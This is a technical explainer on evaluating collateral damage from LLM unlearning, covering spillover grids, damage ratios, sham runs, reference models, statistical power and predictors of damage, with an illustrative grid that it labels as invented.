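The numbers in the grid below are invented. Each is the percentage of the original model's above-chance score that the unlearned model lost.

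| Forgotten subject | Biology test | Cybersecurity test | Code test | Chat test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 80 | 10 | 2 | 15 |
| Cybersecurity | 8 | 80 | 12 | 16 |
| Code | 3 | 50 | 80 | 14 |
| Chat | 30 | 35 | 60 | 80 |

The diagonal, where the model lost 80% each time, shows the intended forgetting. Any loss off the diagonal is spillover if the developer wanted to keep that ability.

Each row shows how much forgetting one subject reduces the model's other abilities. The model that forgot biology lost little in cybersecurity and almost nothing in code, but 15% in chat. Chat also falls by 14% to 16% when the model forgets any of the other three subjects, so the method probably damages conversation in general, perhaps because the retain set contains no conversation. A researcher who had only the biology row might instead conclude that biology and conversation are linked inside the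 model.

The grid is also asymmetric. Forgetting code halves the model's cybersecurity score, while forgetting cybersecurity lowers its code score by only 12%. This could be because attacking software takes programming skill, but most programs have nothing to do with attacks.

Few developers would want a model to forget how to chat, but the row for forgetting chat helps interpret the others. A model that can't follow instructions won't write the function it is asked for in a coding test, so some of the loss in any column may be a loss of the ability to chat.

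Another commenter suggested reducing each row to one number by multiplying the strength of forgetting by the average share of other abilities that the model kept. The biology row would score 0.80 × 0.91, or about 0.73. A model with the same strength of forgetting that lost 27% in chat and nothing in cybersecurity or code would get the same score. The single number can therefore hide a large loss in one ability, as an overall MMLU score can.

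Su and colleagues have come closest to building such a grid. They tested each of their 100 unlearned models on text from all 100 groups of passages, then averaged the results into a ten-by-ten grid of Wikipedia domains. A grid for safety work would also need other columns, including boundary questions like those in WMDP++ and questions about the forgotten subject in other languages and formats.

### The damage ratio

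Su and colleagues summarise each cell with a damage ratio, which divides the damage to the tested text by the damage to the forget set:

$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{PPL}_{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_{\text{before}})\ \text{on the tested text}}{\log(\text{PPL}_{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_{\text{before}})\ \text{on the forget set}}$$

PPL is perplexity, so ρ compares the increase in average loss per token on the tested text with the increase on the forget set. A ratio of 0 means that loss on the tested text did not increase, 1 means that it increased as much as on the forget set, and more than 1 means that it increased more.

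The table shows three ways to calculate such a ratio from their averages for gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Measure of damage | Same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the logarithm of perplexity | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Rise in perplexity itself | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Drop in multiple-choice accuracy | 0.39 | 0.31 |

The accuracy figures come from a separate check, but the models' perplexity in that check gives almost the same ratios as the first row (0.78 and 0.52), so the change of check doesn't explain why the accuracy figures are lower. Starting scores don't explain it either, because dividing each drop in accuracy by the original accuracy still gives lower figures (0.41 and 0.32).

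The measures disagree because perplexity can rise without a loss of knowledge, while accuracy falls only when a wrong option becomes more probable than the right one. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss on it rises by 0.41, but the model still gets the question right. Small drops in confidence across unrelated text can therefore raise perplexity a good deal while changing few answers. A developer who cares about wrong answers should fill the grid with accuracy scores and use log perplexity as an early warning.

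The ratio also gives another possible reason for asymmetry. By the earlier calculus, one small step of gradient ascent raises the loss on the tested text by $\eta\, g_F\cdot g_B$ and on the forget set by $\eta\, g_F\cdot g_F$, so

$$\rho \approx \frac{g_F\cdot g_B}{g_F\cdot g_F}$$

Suppose $g_F = (1, 0)$ and $g_B = (1.2, 1.6)$. Forgetting F gives a ratio of 1.2 on B, while forgetting B gives a ratio of 1.2/4 = 0.3 on F. The overlap is the same in both directions, and the ratios differ because B's gradient is twice as long. An asymmetric grid therefore doesn't prove that one subject depends on the other.

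The ratio becomes unreliable when the model has forgotten very little. In some of Su and colleagues' runs with NPO and UNDIAL, perplexity on the forget set rose by only about 5%. If perplexity on unrelated text rose by 3% in such a run, the ratio would be 0.61, which would suggest widespread damage even though both changes are tiny.

### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

Dividing the damage to other abilities by the amount of forgetting doesn't make methods fully comparable, because damage need not grow in proportion to forgetting. Where the curvature of the loss dominates, doubling the change in the weights quadruples the damage. It is safer to adjust the methods until they all produce the same amount of forgetting, then compare the damage.

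Researchers have more often compared the methods at similar levels of retained knowledge. *DUSK* (2025) stops unlearning after the first pass through the data that brings the score for retained knowledge below 70. This rule is simple but matches the methods only roughly, since one might stop at 69 and another at 50.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, use a finer adjustment. (This is a different team from the one that studied reasoning models.) They mix the weights from before and after unlearning:

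$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

At α = 0 the model is the original, and at α = 1 it is the unlearned one. The chosen α is the largest that still preserves a set share of the original performance on other data. In tests on two small models, forgetting changed smoothly with α, whereas changing the training settings often had abrupt effects.

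The adjustment can change which method looks better. Before it, gradient ascent removed more of the target and NPO kept more of everything else, so neither was clearly ahead. After it, Wang and colleagues compared them by extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete an answer from only a small part of it. When the target was 5% of TOFU's invented authors, Llama-2-7B's extraction strength on it was 0.77 before unlearning, 0.70 after gradient ascent and 0.11 after NPO. When the target was only 1% of them, gradient ascent did better, at 0.13 compared with 0.25 for NPO, so a ranking from one forget set may not hold for another.

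To study spillover, a researcher could choose α so that every method reaches the same score on the forgotten subject. That score should be somewhat above chance, such as 35% on WMDP, where chance is 25%. A model already at chance can't fall much further however long unlearning continues, so two models might both score 25% after very different amounts of damage. The mixed models would also need to be tested in a format other than multiple choice.

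### Sham runs

The test is a sham run, in which the researcher makes the model forget irrelevant text with the same method, settings and number of steps. Like a placebo in a drug trial, it shows how much of the change would have happened anyway. If forgetting biology lowers chat performance by 15% and forgetting passages about canals lowers it by 12%, only about 3 points of the drop are specific to biology. A limited search found no published sham run of this kind.

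Nonsense would be a poor choice of irrelevant text to compare with research papers, because the model already predicts it badly and its gradients may be quite different. Papers on crop yields would match the form of a biology forget set but not its subject, while recipes would match neither. Unlearning each in its own run would help distinguish damage caused by the form of the text from damage that any unlearning would cause.

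Hu and colleagues ran a similar test of the opposite process, retraining unlearned models on various texts to see whether forgotten answers came back. Even "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin used as filler in page designs, could slightly improve the answers. The effect of further training evidently doesn't depend only on the text's subject.

Besides a sham run, researchers need to check the test itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of how ways of running models faster affect their output. That study compared two samples from the same model, so any difference between them had to be noise. It also included changes with a known effect that the test should detect. For unlearning, a researcher could test the original model twice, then test a copy whose coding ability had been deliberately damaged. If the test found damage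 in the first case or missed it in the second, its other results would be unreliable.

### Models that never learned the subject

The grid would need another row for each subject, with scores from a model that never trained on that subject. Those scores would show how much loss is unavoidable, which even a sham run can't show. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) counts a loss as collateral only if such a model would have avoided it.

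*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes that TOFU and another benchmark, MUSE, supply a model trained without the forgotten data, but WMDP's only target is a score of 25%, the result expected from guessing. That target applies to the forgotten subject, not to the model's other abilities. For hazardous biology, the nearest substitutes are models trained on filtered data, like those of O'Brien and colleagues.

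The test may need more than one reference model. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small open models of up to 1.7 billion parameters two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep. For the reference, they repeated the training without the first set. When they rebuilt the reference several times, the loss on reworded versions of the facts varied between builds. For a tenth of the facts, it varied by more than 0.93 (a factor of about 2.5 in probability). If an unlearned model differs from a single reference by less than that, the difference could be an accident of training.

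They also compared methods that had produced the same amount of forgetting. After gradient ascent or NPO, a model's predictions differed from the reference model's about twice as much as after methods that try to restore its earlier predictions on the forgotten facts. Gradient ascent and NPO had made the model worse than the reference on the forgotten facts and, through their retain loss, better than the reference on the facts to keep. An improvement in a column of the grid can therefore also be a side effect. The restoring methods need a copy of the model from before it learned the subject, but developers rarely have one for knowledge from pretraining.

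When no reference model exists, Yang and Yeung suggest comparing the forgotten facts with similar facts that the model never learned. If the model still does better on the forgotten facts, some knowledge remains. In all 45 of their test cases, this check caught the model that had not unlearned anything, and it wrongly rejected the reference model in only one. But it measures only the forgotten subject, so it can't replace a reference model for testing neighbouring subjects.

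Unlearned models vary between training runs as well. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU five times, with different random seeds, and unlearned each copy. With gradient ascent as the unlearning method, both the forgetting and the remaining ability varied over nearly the whole possible range. Each row of the grid therefore needs several runs, because the result of one unlucky run could be mistaken for an effect of the subject.

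### How many questions?

A score from a limited set of questions is uncertain even when the model never changes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, a 95% confidence interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 60% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is ±7.5 points for HumanEval's 164 problems and ±9.6 points for a set of 100 boundary questions. The difference between two models' scores is more uncertain. If each model were tested on a separate set of 164 problems, their scores would have to differ by about 10.6 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

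Before running a test, a researcher can work out how many questions it needs. Suppose accuracy falls from about 60% by δ = 0.02, or 2 points, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Those two choices give the constants 0.84 and 1.96. If the two models answer different questions, each needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}400$$

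It is much cheaper to give both models the same questions and compare them one by one, because hard questions are usually hard for both. Suppose unlearning changes the outcome on 10% of the questions, with 6% going from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. The accuracy still falls by 2 points, but the variance in the formula drops from 0.48 to about 0.10:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.10}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}000$$

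Under the same assumptions, HumanEval could reliably detect only drops of about 7 points or more, and a set of 100 boundary questions could detect only drops of about 9 points or more. The full MMLU could detect a drop of less than 1 point, but only in the average over all its subjects.

HumanEval has a fixed number of problems, but the model can write several programs for each. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, taking ten answers to each question instead of one lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. More answers reduce the effect of random variation in what the model writes, but they can't make up for a narrow choice of problems.

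These figures also assume that the questions are independent, which five questions about one article are not, because a model that has forgotten the article's subject may miss them all. Miller found that accounting for such related questions can triple the standard error, and the same precision would then take nine times as many questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

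A grid also makes many comparisons at once, which raises the chance of a false alarm. The four-by-four example has twelve cells off the diagonal. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 46%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes standard corrections for this. The simplest divides the 5% by twelve, which raises the number of questions needed per column from 2,000 to about 3,400.

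A test with too few items can be unable to detect anything. Yang and Yeung first compared four forgotten facts with four that the model had never learned. Even the clearest possible result would have occurred by chance one time in 70, but because they had up to 20 candidate models to check, they needed a result with a chance probability of at most one in 400. So the test excluded none of the 820 candidates. With 16 never-learned facts instead of four, it excluded 498.

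A small test that finds no significant drop is weak evidence that there was none. To claim that the model's coding ability survived, a researcher should decide beforehand how large a drop would matter, such as 2 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the drop lies below that limit.

### Predicting the damage beforehand

A full grid takes a lot of computing and storage. Su and colleagues needed 100 unlearning runs for each pairing of model and method, and the saved models from one pairing took up about 1.5 terabytes. They therefore tried to predict the damage ratio from the texts alone, before any unlearning.

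Su and colleagues fitted three standard kinds of statistical model to the results: ridge regression, which is linear, and random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees. These predictors use 80 measurements of the forget set, the tested text and the relation between the two, including the length and variety of the passages and the distance between the two sets' average embeddings.

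To test the predictors, they left out the forget sets from one of nine domains at a time, fitted each predictor to the other eight and predicted the missing results. They kept a tenth domain for a final test. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The middle column gives R² for the predictor that did best on the nine domains, and the last column gives the highest R² that any of the three predictors achieved on the tenth.

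| Model and method | Nine domains, one left out at a time | Same predictor on the tenth domain | Best predictor on the tenth domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The middle column is the fairer guide because a developer has to choose a predictor before seeing the damage. In that column, the predictions for UNDIAL stayed accurate on the new domain, but those for gradient ascent became much less accurate on both models, as did those for NPO on Llama. The final test used only one domain, so it's hard to say whether that domain was unusual.

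The distance between the average embeddings was the most informative measurement, and greater distance predicted less damage. Longer passages in the forget set, and passages more similar to one another, predicted more damage. Other work supports the link between distance and damage. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* derives a similar pattern mathematically for simple linear models, and *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds that a language model's answers change most on the retained examples closest to the forget set in its internal representations.

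The smaller effects are less reliable. More variation in passage length predicted more damage when Su and colleagues measured length in characters, but less damage when they measured it in words. The two measures are nearly the same, so the opposite signs probably come from how the regression splits the effect between them.

A simpler predictor may do almost as well for some methods. When Su and colleagues used only the average embeddings to rank the damage on Llama, the rank correlation for UNDIAL was 0.60, compared with 0.59 using all 80 measurements. The full set did better for gradient ascent (0.54 compared with 0.43) and NPO (0.56 compared with 0.35). Elsewhere they report rank correlations of at least 0.86 for UNDIAL under what they describe as the same procedure, so it is unclear exactly how accurate the rankings are.

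Su and colleagues recommend the predictor for deciding which forget sets and tested subjects to examine first, not as a replacement for testing. It predicts a ratio, so a developer would also need to know how strong the forgetting will be to estimate the size of the damage. It has learned only from perplexity on Wikipedia passages, and none of the runs used RMU. It could help a developer choose which encyclopaedia subjects to put in the grid, but they would still need to run the model's programs and read its conversations to fill in the code and chat columns.
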